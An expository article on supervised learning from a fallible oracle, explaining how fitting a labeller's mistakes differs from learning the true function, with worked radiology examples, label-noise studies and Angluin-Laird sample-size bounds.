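# Learning an Oracle's Labels and Learning the True Function

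## What does supervised learning optimise, and what do we want from it?

Supervised learning is the part of machine learning in which a program infers a rule from examples that pair an input, such as a photograph, with a label, such as "cat" or "dog". The program searches for a function that reproduces these labels and also gives good answers for new inputs. The labels may come from a person, a measuring instrument, a suite of software tests or another model, and learning theory calls any such source the oracle. Most oracles make mistakes, so a program that fits an oracle's labels learns what the oracle would report, which can differ from the truth its users usually want.

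A hospital wants a model to read chest CT scans and decide whether a nodule, a small growth in the lung, is cancerous. A radiologist has marked each nodule in several thousand scans as malignant or benign, and the model learns from those labels. Some of the patients later have a biopsy, in which a doctor takes tissue from the nodule and a pathologist examines it under a microscope. The biopsy almost settles whether the nodule is cancerous, which the radiologist had to judge from the scan. In this example, the radiologist is the oracle and the biopsy result stands for the truth. The hospital wants to predict biopsy results, but most of its data can only train a model to predict the radiologist's labels.

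Real projects are in this position because biopsies are scarce. LIDC-IDRI is a public collection of 1,018 chest CT scans in which up to four radiologists scored how malignant each nodule looked, from 1 to 5. *Re-thinking and Re-labeling LIDC-IDRI for Robust Pulmonary Cancer Prediction* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) assessed 53 papers on classifying nodules with deep learning and found that 40 used LIDC-IDRI. The radiologists had no clinical records and scored every nodule as though it belonged to a 60-year-old male smoker. *Beyond Size and Growth* (2025), a study of lung cancer screening, identifies only 77 cancers in the collection that biopsy or surgery had confirmed, compared with more than five hundred nodules whose only label was the median of the radiologists' scores. *Fusion of Radiomics and Gated Graph Attention Network* (Guo, Yu and Yin, 2026) still tests a nodule classifier on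 the collection, but warns that the scores are radiologists' assessments and not confirmed diagnoses.

### The set-up in symbols

In this example, an input x is a scan, and the input distribution D describes how often each kind of scan turns up at the hospital. The target function f assigns each input its correct label, with f(x) = 1 if the nodule is malignant and f(x) = 0 if it is benign. We idealise by assuming that every scan has a single correct label. The oracle receives x and returns a label y, and it is fallible if y sometimes differs from f(x). The learner uses a training sample of m pairs, (x₁, y₁) to (xₘ, yₘ), to pick a function h from a hypothesis class H, the set of functions available to it. For a neural network of fixed design, H contains one function for every possible setting of the network's weights.

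A loss function defines what counts as a mistake and how bad each mistake is. The simplest assigns 1 to a wrong label and 0 to a right one, so the average loss is an error rate. Lin, in *Machine Learning Foundations*, a lecture course at National Taiwan University, gives the example of a fingerprint reader at the entrance to the CIA, where this loss would be a poor choice because admitting an intruder is a thousand times as bad as turning away an employee. Similarly, a missed cancer and an unnecessary biopsy are not equally bad. The error rate ignores such differences but keeps the arithmetic simple.

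Even with this loss, a model has three error rates, and minimising each is a separate problem. Its empirical disagreement is the share of the training sample on which its prediction differs from the oracle's label. Its disagreement rate is the probability that its prediction differs from the oracle's label on a new input. Its true risk is the probability that its prediction differs from the target function's value on a new input.

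| Quantity | Choose h in H to minimise | What measuring it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical disagreement | emp(h) = (number of i with h(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ) / m | the training sample |
| Disagreement rate | dis(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y], for x from D and y from the oracle | fresh inputs with the same oracle's labels |
| True risk | risk(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)], for x from D | fresh inputs with correct labels |

Training works on the first problem, a strategy called empirical risk minimisation, but the hospital cares about the third. Much of statistical learning theory concerns the step from the first to the second. If the examples are independent draws and H is not too rich for the sample size, then emp(h) is close to dis(h) for every h in H, and a function that does well on the sample will do well on new labels from the same source. Lin notes that this guarantee still holds when the labels are noisy. It holds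 because it concerns only how well h predicts the labels, whether or not they are correct. Getting from the disagreement rate to the true risk requires further knowledge of how the oracle errs, which more labels from the same radiologist do not by themselves supply.

Test sets have the same limitation. If the hospital holds back a thousand scans and scores the model against the radiologist's marks, a result of 95 per cent means the model agrees with the radiologist on 95 per cent of them. To estimate the true risk, the hospital needs gold labels, a small set of labels it trusts to be correct, such as those for the biopsied cases.

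The term "risk" is commonly used for both error against the true function and disagreement with the oracle's labels. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a network's "population risk" as its expected loss against Y, the label that comes with the data. When the oracle is fallible, this standard definition describes a disagreement rate. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) reserves "risk" for comparisons with an honest oracle and uses "disagreement rate" wherever the labels may be faulty.

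Which labels should count as gold depends on the question. In the chest X-ray collection MIMIC-CXR, the labels come from radiologists' written reports. *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth* (2026) compares them with expert readings of the images and finds that, for an enlarged heart, the labels picked out 1 per cent of the cases that the experts confirmed. Expert readings are the gold labels in this comparison, but their accuracy is in question in the nodule example.

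### From correct oracles to faulty ones

The vocabulary goes back to Valiant (1984), *A Theory of the Learnable*, one of the founding papers of computational learning theory. Valiant gave the learner two routines. EXAMPLES returned random positive instances of the concept to be learned, and ORACLE reported whether a case submitted by the learner was an instance. Valiant suggested that in a real system the oracle might be a human expert, a database of past observations or a deduction system, but its answers were correct by definition in every case.

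Later versions of the theory usually replace the two routines with one. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) describes an example oracle that draws x from D and returns it with f(x), and defines a hypothesis's error as the probability that it differs from f. This oracle's labels are always correct, so the disagreement rate equals the true risk. A learner may still go wrong because of an unlucky sample or too little computing time.

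*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) studies an oracle that draws x from D but, independently for each example, reports the wrong label with a fixed probability below one half. Angluin and Laird give the example of a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by sight, using the results of thorough searches. Searches occasionally miss a smuggler's stash or find contraband that somebody else hid in an innocent traveller's luggage. The official learns from the search results but has to recognise actual smugglers. In Diochnos's definition of successful learning, the training examples come from the noisy oracle, but accuracy is measured against the noiseless one.

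### A bound on the true risk

Let η be the oracle's own error rate, the probability that y ≠ f(x), whatever pattern its mistakes follow. Suppose the model is wrong about some scan. Then either the model differs from the radiologist on that scan, or the radiologist is wrong about it too, because a model that agrees with a correct radiologist is correct. The probability that the model is wrong therefore cannot exceed the sum of the other two probabilities:

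risk(h) ≤ dis(h) + η

If the radiologist is wrong on 10 per cent of scans and the model differs from the radiologist on 5 per cent, the model is wrong on at most 15 per cent. This is a form of the triangle inequality. Angluin and Laird measure the distance between two rules by the probability that they classify a random input differently, and the model's distance from the truth is at most its distance from the radiologist plus the radiologist's distance from the truth.

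The bound is often loose, and with only two possible labels one can work out by how much. Where the radiologist is wrong and the model differs from the radiologist, the model must be right. Yet the bound charges for that scan twice, once as a disagreement and once as an oracle error. Taking both charges off gives an equation:

risk(h) = dis(h) + η − 2 Pr[h(x) ≠ y and y ≠ f(x)]

Suppose the radiologist errs on 10 scans in 100 and a model disagrees with the radiologist on 10 of the same 100. If the disagreements fall on the radiologist's ten errors, the model makes no mistakes. If half of them do, it makes 10, and if none do, it makes 20. The upper bound is 20 in all three cases, and someone who sees only the disagreement rate can't tell which case applies.

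The target function differs from the oracle exactly where the oracle errs, so its disagreement rate is η. The bound therefore allows it a true risk of up to 2η, although its true risk is zero. Diochnos derives the same disagreement rate for the best hypothesis under random label errors, provided H contains the target function. If the radiologist's mistakes follow a pattern that a model can copy, a model that copies all of them has a disagreement rate of zero. Selecting models by their agreement with the radiologist would then rank that model above the target function, even though its true risk is η, the most the bound allows.

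### Four sources of error

A trained model can miss the target function because H contains no function close enough to it (approximation error), the sample is too small to single out the best function in H (estimation error), or the training procedure stops short of the best fit to the sample (optimisation error). It can also miss because the oracle's labels are wrong.

The first two have long been part of learning theory. *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms* (2018) credits Bousquet and Bottou (2008) with pointing out the benefit of including optimisation error, which allows the analysis of algorithms that only approximate the best fit, as most practical algorithms do. Angluin and Laird had already shown that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can be computationally intractable.

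How the oracle's errors enter is easiest to see from the baseline that the other errors share. Let b be the Bayes classifier of the oracle's labels, the rule that gives each scan the label the radiologist is most likely to give it. No function has a lower disagreement rate. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, write the gap between a trained model and the best possible one as an exact sum of approximation, estimation and optimisation error. When the training objective is agreement with the radiologist, that gap is dis(h) − dis(b), and f appears nowhere in it. To bring f in, note that dis(b) can be no larger than dis(f), which equals η. Substituting into the earlier bound gives:

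risk(h) ≤ approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error + 2η

The first three terms depend on resources, and reducing one can increase another. *Stochastic, Distributed and Federated Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) explains that a larger class of functions lowers approximation error but can raise estimation error through overfitting, and that more data lowers estimation error but increases the computation needed to reach a given quality of fit. With enough capacity, data and computing power, all three terms can become small together. The model then approaches b, except perhaps on scans where the radiologist is equally likely to give either label.

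Nothing in that process moves b closer to f. How far apart they are depends on the kind of mistakes the oracle makes as well as how often it makes them. A radiologist who mislabels every scan with probability 10 per cent is still most likely to give the correct label on each one, so b equals f. A second radiologist is always right on four fifths of the scans and wrong slightly more than half the time on the remaining fifth. The overall error rate is again about 10 per cent, but b is now wrong on that entire fifth. With unlimited data, a model trained on the first radiologist's labels would learn f, while a model trained on the second's would have an error rate almost twice the radiologist's own. Maier and colleagues argue more generally that even a model that perfectly satisfied its training objective would keep whatever error separates that objective from what its developers intended.

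Zhang and colleagues ran a real version of the nodule example. They trained a network on the LIDC-IDRI scores and tested it on 180 nodules that had been diagnosed by biopsy, half of them malignant. The network caught 88 of the 90 cancers but recognised only 21 of the 90 benign nodules, an accuracy of 60.6 per cent. They also trained on the biopsy results directly, using part of the 180 at a time and testing on the rest. That gave 61.7 per cent, with the mistakes spread almost evenly over the two classes. So a large set of fallible labels and a small set of correct ones led to nearly the same accuracy but quite different errors. More biopsies would probably have helped the second network, while more scores of the same kind might only have made the first more consistent in calling nodules malignant.

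On that reading, the radiologists caused the first network's false alarms, but some of the false alarms may have another cause. The biopsied nodules came from a different group of patients, and a benign nodule that somebody thought worth a biopsy probably looks more suspicious than most benign nodules.

An experiment on prostate MRI avoids the difficulty by comparing two sets of labels for the same patients. In *Bridging the gap between prostate radiology and pathology through machine learning*, Bhattacharya, Lim and colleagues (2021) trained four network designs on scans of 75 men, using either tumour outlines that radiologists had drawn on the scans or outlines derived from microscope slides of the prostate after its removal. The radiologists had missed some cancers, and the lesions they outlined had about three quarters of the volume that pathology showed. Networks trained on the radiologists'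 outlines did worse than networks trained on the pathology outlines, even though the researchers had already used pathology to discard the radiologists' false alarms, leaving mainly omissions and undersized outlines. The pathology labels were also open to question, because software had to align the slides with the scans, and a second oracle, another deep-learning model, graded how aggressive the tumours were.

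## Why do an oracle's mistakes appear as noise?

The label for whether a nodule is malignant often changes from one reading of its scan to the next, even though the true answer stays the same. In *Inter- and intraobserver variation between radiologists*, four radiologists each read the same 65 CT scans of the lungs twice and called each scan normal or abnormal. The most consistent radiologist changed the label on 11 scans, and the least consistent on 21. In *COVID-19 pneumonia chest radiographic severity score*, one radiologist graded 1,208 chest X-rays twice and gave 69 per cent of them the same grade both times. For nearly all the others, the two grades were one step apart.

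A learner trained on an oracle's labels gets several different answers where the target function has only one. This variation looks like the random error of a measuring instrument, which averages out over many readings. Some of an oracle's mistakes also average out, but others recur whenever a similar scan appears.

### Where the spread comes from

The simplest mistakes are lapses, as when a tired reader clicks the wrong box and would correct it if told. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) attributes random disagreement to temporary factors such as inattention and fatigue. But lapses may account for little of the inconsistency. In *The Confusion is Real* (2026), people labelled low-quality images, some of which appeared twice, and they gave the repeated images the same label 83 per cent of the time. Yet they identified at most two slips in their own answers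 across 100 images. For one blurred picture of a boy, 71 per cent of the participants changed their label, probably because the picture did not show enough to determine the right one.

Annotators also differ from one another. One radiologist might call any large nodule suspicious, while another might do so only if its edge is ragged. Even if each is consistent, a file that mixes their labels without naming them will contain different answers for similar scans. If the hospital assigns scans at random, the learner can't tell from a scan who read it, so the difference between the two radiologists looks like random error. But if the stricter radiologist reads every scan from one scanner that produces recognisable images, a model can learn to apply the stricter standard to those images.

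Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, estimated how much labelling errors in a language task varied with the item, the annotator and the labelling round. Four annotators judged, for each of 500 pairs of sentences, whether one sentence followed from the other. The researchers modelled the log-odds of an error as a sum of effects for the sentence pair, the annotator and the round, and the standard deviations of these effects were 0.74, 0.30 and 0.22. Errors therefore depended more on the sentence pair than on who labelled it or when. However, the researchers had no independent answer key, so they defined an error as a departure from the annotators' consensus, and a mistake that all four shared counted as a correct label. They also found that ambiguous pairs had nine times the odds of error, but that figure is partly circular because they used the labels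 to decide which pairs were ambiguous.

Missing information has a less predictable effect, because an oracle that can't settle a case may guess, which scatters its labels, or fall back on a habit, which produces the same mistake every time. The LIDC-IDRI radiologists' assumption that every patient was a 60-year-old male smoker worked like a habit. It would tend to raise the scores of nodules in young non-smokers, however many radiologists took part.

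The learner can lack information too. Suppose the hospital shrinks each scan before training, and a smooth nodule and a ragged one end up as the same picture. The radiologist saw the full scans and correctly gave them different labels, so the learner receives one input with two labels.

Even an apparent lapse may follow a pattern. *Why we still miss breast cancers* describes "satisfaction of search", in which a radiologist finds one abnormality and stops looking. Somebody who knew that the image contained two lesions could have predicted that the radiologist would miss the second. According to the same review, nearly half of all missed breast cancers are visible in retrospect on earlier images, so in those cases the radiologist had the information and failed to use it.

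A radiologist's error rate likewise depends on the cases. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites an average of 3 to 5 per cent in day-to-day work and about 30 per cent in retrospective studies. Several of the retrospective studies it lists used earlier images of patients whose cancer was found later, and these cases are much harder than the ones a radiologist sees on an ordinary day.

### Which errors average out

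The distinction is easiest to state for labels that are numbers, such as a nodule's diameter. Write the oracle's label for input x as

y = f(x) + b(x) + e

Here f(x) is the correct value and b(x) is the systematic error, which is the oracle's average error on that input. The remainder, e, is the random error, which varies from one reading to the next and averages zero at each x. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) makes the same distinction, describing random errors as having no consistent direction and systematic errors as predictable departures from the intended meaning. The equation assumes almost nothing about the oracle, because any label with a finite average can be split this way.

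Now score a model h by its expected squared difference from a fresh label. Substituting for y and expanding the square gives three terms:

E[(h − y)²] = E[(h − f − b)²] − 2E[(h − f − b)e] + E[e²]

The middle term is zero. At any fixed x, the quantity h − f − b is a fixed number and e averages zero, so their product averages zero as well. This holds at every x, and therefore over all of them. Since e has mean zero, E[e²] is its variance, which leaves

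E[(h − y)²] = E[(h − f − b)²] + Var(e)

The model appears only in the first term. Random error worsens every model's score by the same amount, so it doesn't change which model is best. The first term reaches its minimum of zero when h = f + b. With unlimited data and a rich enough hypothesis class, the best fit to the oracle is therefore the truth plus the oracle's systematic error, and that fit's squared error against the truth is E[b²].

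Suppose a nodule is 8 mm across and a radiologist's measurements of it average 9 mm, with a standard deviation of 2 mm. The mean of 100 independent measurements has a standard deviation of only 0.2 mm, but it is still centred on 9 mm. Hospitals don't measure a nodule 100 times, but a model that gives similar answers for similar scans averages across patients, which likewise reduces the random error but leaves the 1 mm overestimate.

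The middle term vanishes only for labels that were not used to choose h. A flexible model can fit the particular values of e in its training sample, and then the random errors affect which model looks best. More data reduces this problem.

For yes-or-no labels, f(x) is 1 or 0 as before. Let q(x) be the probability that the oracle mislabels x. The average label is then 1 − q(x) for a malignant nodule and q(x) for a benign one, so b(x) is −q(x) or +q(x), which is not zero even when every mistake is a lapse. If the radiologist slips on 10 per cent of all scans, a model fitted by squared error will give malignant nodules a score of 0.9 and benign ones a score of 0.1. Thresholding these scores at one half gives the Bayes classifier of her labels, which is wrong only on scans where q(x) is above one half.

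### One radiologist, two learners

In the formula, b can depend on everything in the scan, but a learner may be able to represent only part of the scan. The same mistakes can therefore be random error for one learner and systematic error for another.

Suppose half of all scans show a lesion. Ninety per cent of scans are clear, and the radiologist errs on 5 per cent of those. The other 10 per cent are faint. She misses the lesion in 70 per cent of the faint scans that have one and reports a lesion in 70 per cent of the faint scans that have none. Her overall error rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 70% = 4.5% + 7% = 11.5%.

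Two models learn from an unlimited supply of the radiologist's labels, and each learns the rule in its hypothesis class that disagrees with her least. The coarse model can tell whether a scan shows a lesion, but no rule in its class treats faint scans differently from clear ones. She marked a lesion on 88.5 per cent of all scans that have one and on 11.5 per cent of those that don't, so the coarse model's best rule is to report a lesion exactly when there is one. This rule disagrees with her on the 11.5 per cent of scans she got wrong, and its true risk is zero.

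The fine model can also represent faintness, so it can learn different answers for clear and faint scans. Her labels are wrong on only 5 per cent of clear scans, so the model learns the correct answer there. On faint scans her labels are wrong 70 per cent of the time, so the model learns the wrong answer, which disagrees with her labels only 30 per cent of the time.

| Model | Answer on clear scans | Answer on faint scans | Disagreement rate | True risk |
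|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | correct | correct | 4.5% + 7% = 11.5% | 0% |
| Fine | correct | reversed | 4.5% + 3% = 7.5% | 10% |

A hospital that compared the two models on new scans labelled by the same radiologist would choose the fine model, even though it is wrong on every faint scan.

Under squared error, the labels have a variance of 0.885 × 0.115, or about 0.102, around the coarse model's best possible prediction. For the fine model, the variance is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.3, or about 0.064. The difference of 0.038 comes from the change in her error rate between clear and faint scans, which the fine model can learn but the coarse model can't distinguish from random error.

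The example assumes that lesions are equally common in clear and faint scans and that labels are unlimited. It also assumes that the radiologist is wrong on more than half of the faint scans. Something in those scans must mislead her, because she would be right half the time by guessing. If she had been wrong on 40 per cent of them, both models would have learned the truth. The most demanding assumption is that the coarse model recognises faint lesions that the radiologist gets wrong, yet cannot represent faintness itself. A real model would have that combination of abilities only by luck.

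A more capable learner can also end up closer to the truth. If the same radiologist reads a set of scans of which 70 per cent are faint, she is wrong on 50.5 per cent overall. The coarse model then matches her labels best by reversing its answer on every scan, which gives it a true risk of 100 per cent. The fine model reverses its answer only on the faint scans, so its true risk is 70 per cent.

### Noise from a correct oracle

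Labels can look noisy to a learner even when all of them are correct. Suppose every label comes from a biopsy and the model's only input is the nodule's diameter. Some 12 mm nodules are malignant and others are benign, so no rule based on diameter classifies them all correctly. Textbooks call this error deterministic noise, the part of the target function f that the hypothesis class H cannot express. If h* is the function in H closest to f, the deterministic noise at x is f(x) − h*(x).

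The part of the target function that a model cannot represent looks much like random error in a single training sample. It does similar damage, because a flexible model may distort its overall shape to match points it cannot otherwise fit. The remedies differ, however. A second biopsy of the same nodule would give the same answer, so repeating the labels does not help, but letting the model use the nodule's shape and edge might. Repeated readings do average out a radiologist's random errors, which a richer hypothesis class cannot make predictable.

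The coarse model in the faint-scan example had no deterministic noise, since it could express f exactly. It could not express a pattern in the radiologist's mistakes, and it was better off without that pattern. A model that cannot express part of f has higher true risk as a result. From the oracle's labels alone, nobody can tell whether a model is missing part of f or a pattern in the oracle's mistakes.

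### How people actually err

*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) compares three models that researchers use to simulate faulty labels. In symmetric noise, every label has the same chance of being wrong. In class-dependent noise, the chance depends on the true class, so trucks might attract more errors than frogs. In instance-dependent noise, it also depends on the individual input. The paper illustrates this third model with a photograph of a dog. As the contrast drops, the fur and snout disappear, leaving a silhouette that could well be a cat's. The paper's labels came from image classifiers, though, so the example shows how such errors could arise but not how often people make them.

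In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) collected labelling errors from real people. They paid 747 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes such as truck, cat and frog. Three workers labelled each image, at a base rate of three cents for ten images. The researchers took the official labels as the truth but did not use them to screen the workers. They rejected only people who answered in fixed patterns, so the resulting dataset, CIFAR-10N, still contains errors from ordinary carelessness.

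A single worker's label was wrong for 17 to 18 per cent of the images, and a majority vote of three workers was wrong for 9.03 per cent. At least one of the three labels was wrong for 40.21 per cent of the images. If errors had been independent and equally likely for every label, about 44 per cent of the images would have had at least one wrong label, and the vote would have been wrong for at most 8.3 per cent. The errors were therefore slightly more concentrated on some images than chance would predict, but voting still cut the error rate by about half.

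For the companion collection CIFAR-100N, which has a hundred classes, one worker labelled each image by choosing one of 20 broad groups and then a class within it. The final label was wrong for 40.20 per cent of the images and the broad group for 25.60 per cent. Some of the labels counted as wrong are legitimate disagreements, as when a worker chose "man" for a picture of a man holding a flatfish, officially labelled "flatfish". But for pine trees, shrews and streetcars, workers chose one particular wrong class more often than the right one. Collecting more labels from similar workers and taking the most common answer would probably have repeated these mistakes.

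Wei and colleagues then tested whether the workers' errors depended on the image as well as its class. They sorted the images in each class into five groups with similar visual features and recorded the labels that workers gave each group. For comparison, they generated artificial labels with the same error rates for each class but without regard to the image. The workers' errors varied far more between groups than the artificial ones did, and models trained on the two kinds of label also behave differently. The difference in variation was statistically significant for every class except automobiles in CIFAR-10N, but for only about half of the classes in CIFAR-100N. They conclude that errors in the remaining classes may depend on the class alone, although a test with roughly a hundred labels per group could easily have missed a weaker pattern.

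Tao, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *Radiomic analysis of cohort-specific diagnostic errors in reading dense mammograms*, tested whether specialists' mistakes can be predicted from the image, which is almost exactly what the definition of systematic error requires. They had 36 radiologists from China and Australia read 60 mammograms, then trained a program on measures of texture and brightness to pick out the areas that drew the most errors. The program's score was the probability that it ranked a randomly chosen error-prone area above an easier one, so 0.5 is chance. For healthy areas that readers mistook for cancer, it scored between 0.83 and 0.86 on the Chinese readers and between 0.65 and 0.75 on the Australian ones. It did worse on missed cancers, and one of the Australian scores was 0.505. The misses may still not be random, because the set contained only 21 cancers and a program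 with better measurements might have found a pattern in them.

Studies from 2026 address this question by giving several people the same difficult images. In *Incidental Malignancies in the Emergency Department*, Takayasu, Miyamoto and colleagues (2026) showed ten off-duty emergency physicians CT scans of nine cancers that emergency physicians had missed and radiologists had later reported, mixed with nine cancer-free scans. The physicians had three minutes for each case. Three of the cancers were missed by all ten physicians, and seven by a majority. Each physician found between two and four, with no significant difference between them. Fatigue is therefore an unlikely explanation for most of these misses, and a majority vote would have missed the same seven cancers. However, the study selected cancers that had already been missed, so it does not show how common such scans are.

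In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) used neural networks to identify difficult cases. They showed six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, 190 close-up images of skin lesions that the networks consistently got wrong and 80 that every network got right. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa between the dermatologists' diagnoses and the reference labels was 0.61 on the easy images and 0.08 on the difficult ones. Wrong reference labels could explain part of that drop, since networks and doctors would both appear to fail on a mislabelled image. But the dermatologists also agreed less with one another on the difficult images, with a kappa of 0.275 compared with 0.456, which suggests that many of the images really were hard to read. The dermatologists had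 trouble with 18 of the 270 images because of blur or other quality problems.

In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) analysed how people classified photographs distorted in various ways and to various degrees. Under mild and moderate distortion, people tended to fail on the same images. When the distortion was so strong that their accuracy fell to chance, the overlap in their failures dropped sharply. A partly legible image can mislead many people in the same way, but people can only guess at an image with nothing recognisable in it, and their guesses are closer to random error.

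Models that supply labels can make very consistent mistakes. In *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to imitate human labelling errors. It filed a book called *Islam: A Concise Introduction* under "Middle East" instead of "World", a mistake with an obvious source in the text. *A Methodological Guide* counts the randomness in how language models choose words among the causes of random error, but *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* (2026) gives a reason to expect little from asking a model several times and averaging its answers. It examines models that read text from images, and finds that their misreadings recur on the same items far more often than independent errors would, even with random sampling switched on. When one of these models misread the same text twice, it produced the same wrong text in 98.9 per cent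 of cases, compared with 45.6 per cent in a simulation with independent errors. A model from another family also repeated its mistakes more often than independent errors would, but by a much smaller margin.

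## When does fitting the oracle's labels find the true function?

The easiest fallible oracle to learn from, studied by Angluin and Laird, mislabels each input independently with the same probability η, below one half. With enough labels from a radiologist like this, the model that agrees with her most often is also the most accurate one available.

### One error rate for every scan

With only two possible labels, a model h can differ from the radiologist in two ways. Either her label is right and the model is wrong, or her label is wrong and the model is right. Her mistakes are independent of the scan, and therefore of whether the model is wrong about it, so the probabilities multiply:

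dis(h) = (1 − η) × risk(h) + η × (1 − risk(h)) = η + (1 − 2η) × risk(h)

Because η is below one half, 1 − 2η is positive, and the disagreement rate increases linearly with the true risk. If the radiologist errs on 10 per cent of scans, a model with a true risk of 5 per cent disagrees with her on 14 per cent, and a model with a true risk of 15 per cent disagrees on 22 per cent. Both measures rank models in the same order, so minimising either one gives the same solutions. As Diochnos points out, this holds even if the hypothesis class H does not contain the target function f. The learner then finds the function in H that is closest to f.

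The equation can also be solved for the model's error rate. If a hospital knew that its radiologist mislabelled exactly 10 per cent of scans at random, and its model disagreed with the radiologist on 14 per cent, it could infer without any biopsies that the model was wrong on 5 per cent. This works only because the radiologist's errors are independent of the model's, which determines how often both are wrong on the same scan.

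### How many labels it takes

Random errors preserve the models' ranking but shrink the measured difference between them. The two models above differ by 10 percentage points in true risk but by 8 in disagreement rate. If the radiologist erred on 45 per cent of scans, the models would disagree with her on 45.5 and 46.5 per cent, and a small sample could easily reverse their order.

Angluin and Laird worked out how large a sample prevents this. In the form that Diochnos gives, H is finite and contains f, |H| is the number of functions in it, and η_b is a known upper limit on η that is itself below one half. If the number of labels m satisfies

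m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε² (1 − 2η_b)²)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in H with the fewest disagreements on the sample has a true risk below ε.

The proof uses the linear relation between true risk and disagreement rate. The target function f has a disagreement rate of η, and any function with a true risk of ε or more has a rate of at least η + (1 − 2η)ε, so the gap is at least (1 − 2η)ε. If every function's rate on the sample is within less than half this gap of its expected rate, f has fewer disagreements than every such function, and the learner cannot pick one of them. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from its expected value, shows that the chance of an error at least this large for any one function is at most 2 exp(−mε²(1 − 2η)²/2). Multiplying by |H| bounds the chance that any function in H has such an error, and solving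 for m gives the bound on the sample size. The gap is squared in the bound because halving the error of an average takes four times as many observations.

For a class of a million functions, with ε and δ both 0.05, the bound comes to about 14,000 labels multiplied by 1/(1 − 2η_b)²:

| Upper limit on the oracle's error rate | 1/(1 − 2η_b)² | Labels sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | about 1.6 | about 22,000 |
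| 0.30 | 6.25 | about 88,000 |
| 0.45 | 100 | about 1,400,000 |

An error rate of 10 per cent therefore requires relatively few extra labels, while going from 30 to 45 per cent multiplies the number of labels by 16. These numbers are sufficient but often more than necessary, and Diochnos cites a sharper bound by Laird that grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². For infinite classes, a measure of the class's richness, such as its VC dimension (the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way), replaces ln|H|, but the factor 1/(1 − 2η_b)² remains.

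A learner that has no upper limit on η can find one from the labels. Angluin and Laird's procedure tries 1/4, then 3/8, then 7/16, halving the distance to one half each time. At each step it draws a larger sample and stops if some function in H disagrees with the labels at a rate far enough below the value being tried. This works because the lowest disagreement rate in H is η, provided that H contains f and the errors are random. If the errors are systematic, the lowest rate can be lower than η. In the faint-scan example, the fine model disagreed with the radiologist on 7.5 per cent of scans, although she was wrong on 11.5 per cent.

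### Error rates that vary from scan to scan

A radiologist finds some scans harder than others, so a single error rate is unrealistic. Massart noise is a model of label errors that allows the rate to vary but keeps it below a ceiling. If q(x) is again the probability that the oracle mislabels x, Massart noise requires that q(x) ≤ q_max for every x, where q_max is below one half. Repeating the earlier calculation at each scan, and then averaging, gives

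dis(h) = η + E[(1 − 2q(x)) × wrong(x)]

where η is now the average of q(x), and wrong(x) is 1 if h(x) ≠ f(x) and 0 otherwise. Each of the model's mistakes still raises its disagreement rate, by an amount that depends on how reliable the radiologist is on that scan. The target function makes no mistakes, so no function has a lower disagreement rate. Put another way, the correct label is the most probable label on every scan, which makes f the Bayes classifier of the oracle's labels.

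That argument holds only if f is deterministic, meaning that each input has one correct label. A blurred picture might instead match many nodules, 60 per cent of them malignant. If the radiologist misses 30 per cent of the malignant ones but never raises a false alarm, she labels only 42 per cent of the nodules malignant. The most probable label then changes from malignant to benign, even though both her error rates are below one half.

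The argument also requires more of the hypothesis class H than it would if the error rate were constant. The learner can still find f by minimising disagreements if H contains it, but otherwise the function in H with the fewest disagreements may not be the most accurate. For example, one model might be wrong on 6 per cent of scans, none of which the radiologist ever mislabels, while another is wrong on 10 per cent, each of which she has a 40 per cent chance of mislabelling. The first model's disagreement rate is then 6 percentage points above f's, and the second's is only 10 × (1 − 2 × 0.4) = 2 points above it. A learner choosing between them by disagreement rate would pick the less accurate one.

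The damage is limited because each mistake counts for at least 1 − 2q_max and at most 1. If the best function in H has a true risk of ρ, the function with the lowest disagreement rate has a true risk of at most ρ/(1 − 2q_max). In the example, that limit is 6 per cent divided by 0.2, or 30 per cent. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017) proved a version for any number of classes in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*. The limit is of little use when q_max is near one half, but if H nearly contains f and the oracle is fairly reliable everywhere, the function with the lowest disagreement rate also has a low true risk.

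If H contains f, uneven error rates do not increase the number of labels that the learner needs. Diochnos presents a proof by Sloan that covers an even less helpful oracle, in which an adversary gets an opportunity to flip each label with a probability below one half and decides whether to use it. If the adversary used every opportunity, the labels would have ordinary constant-rate noise, and in a large enough sample f would have fewer disagreements than any bad function. The same bound holds when the adversary leaves some of those labels alone, because each label left unflipped removes one disagreement from f and at most one from any other function, so f still has fewer disagreements than any bad function. Massart noise is a special case, in which the adversary has an opportunity with probability q_max and uses it with probability q(x)/q_max.

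The labels at risk of being flipped must be selected at random. If an adversary could select them, it could flip just over half the labels in one region, and the learner would get that whole region wrong.

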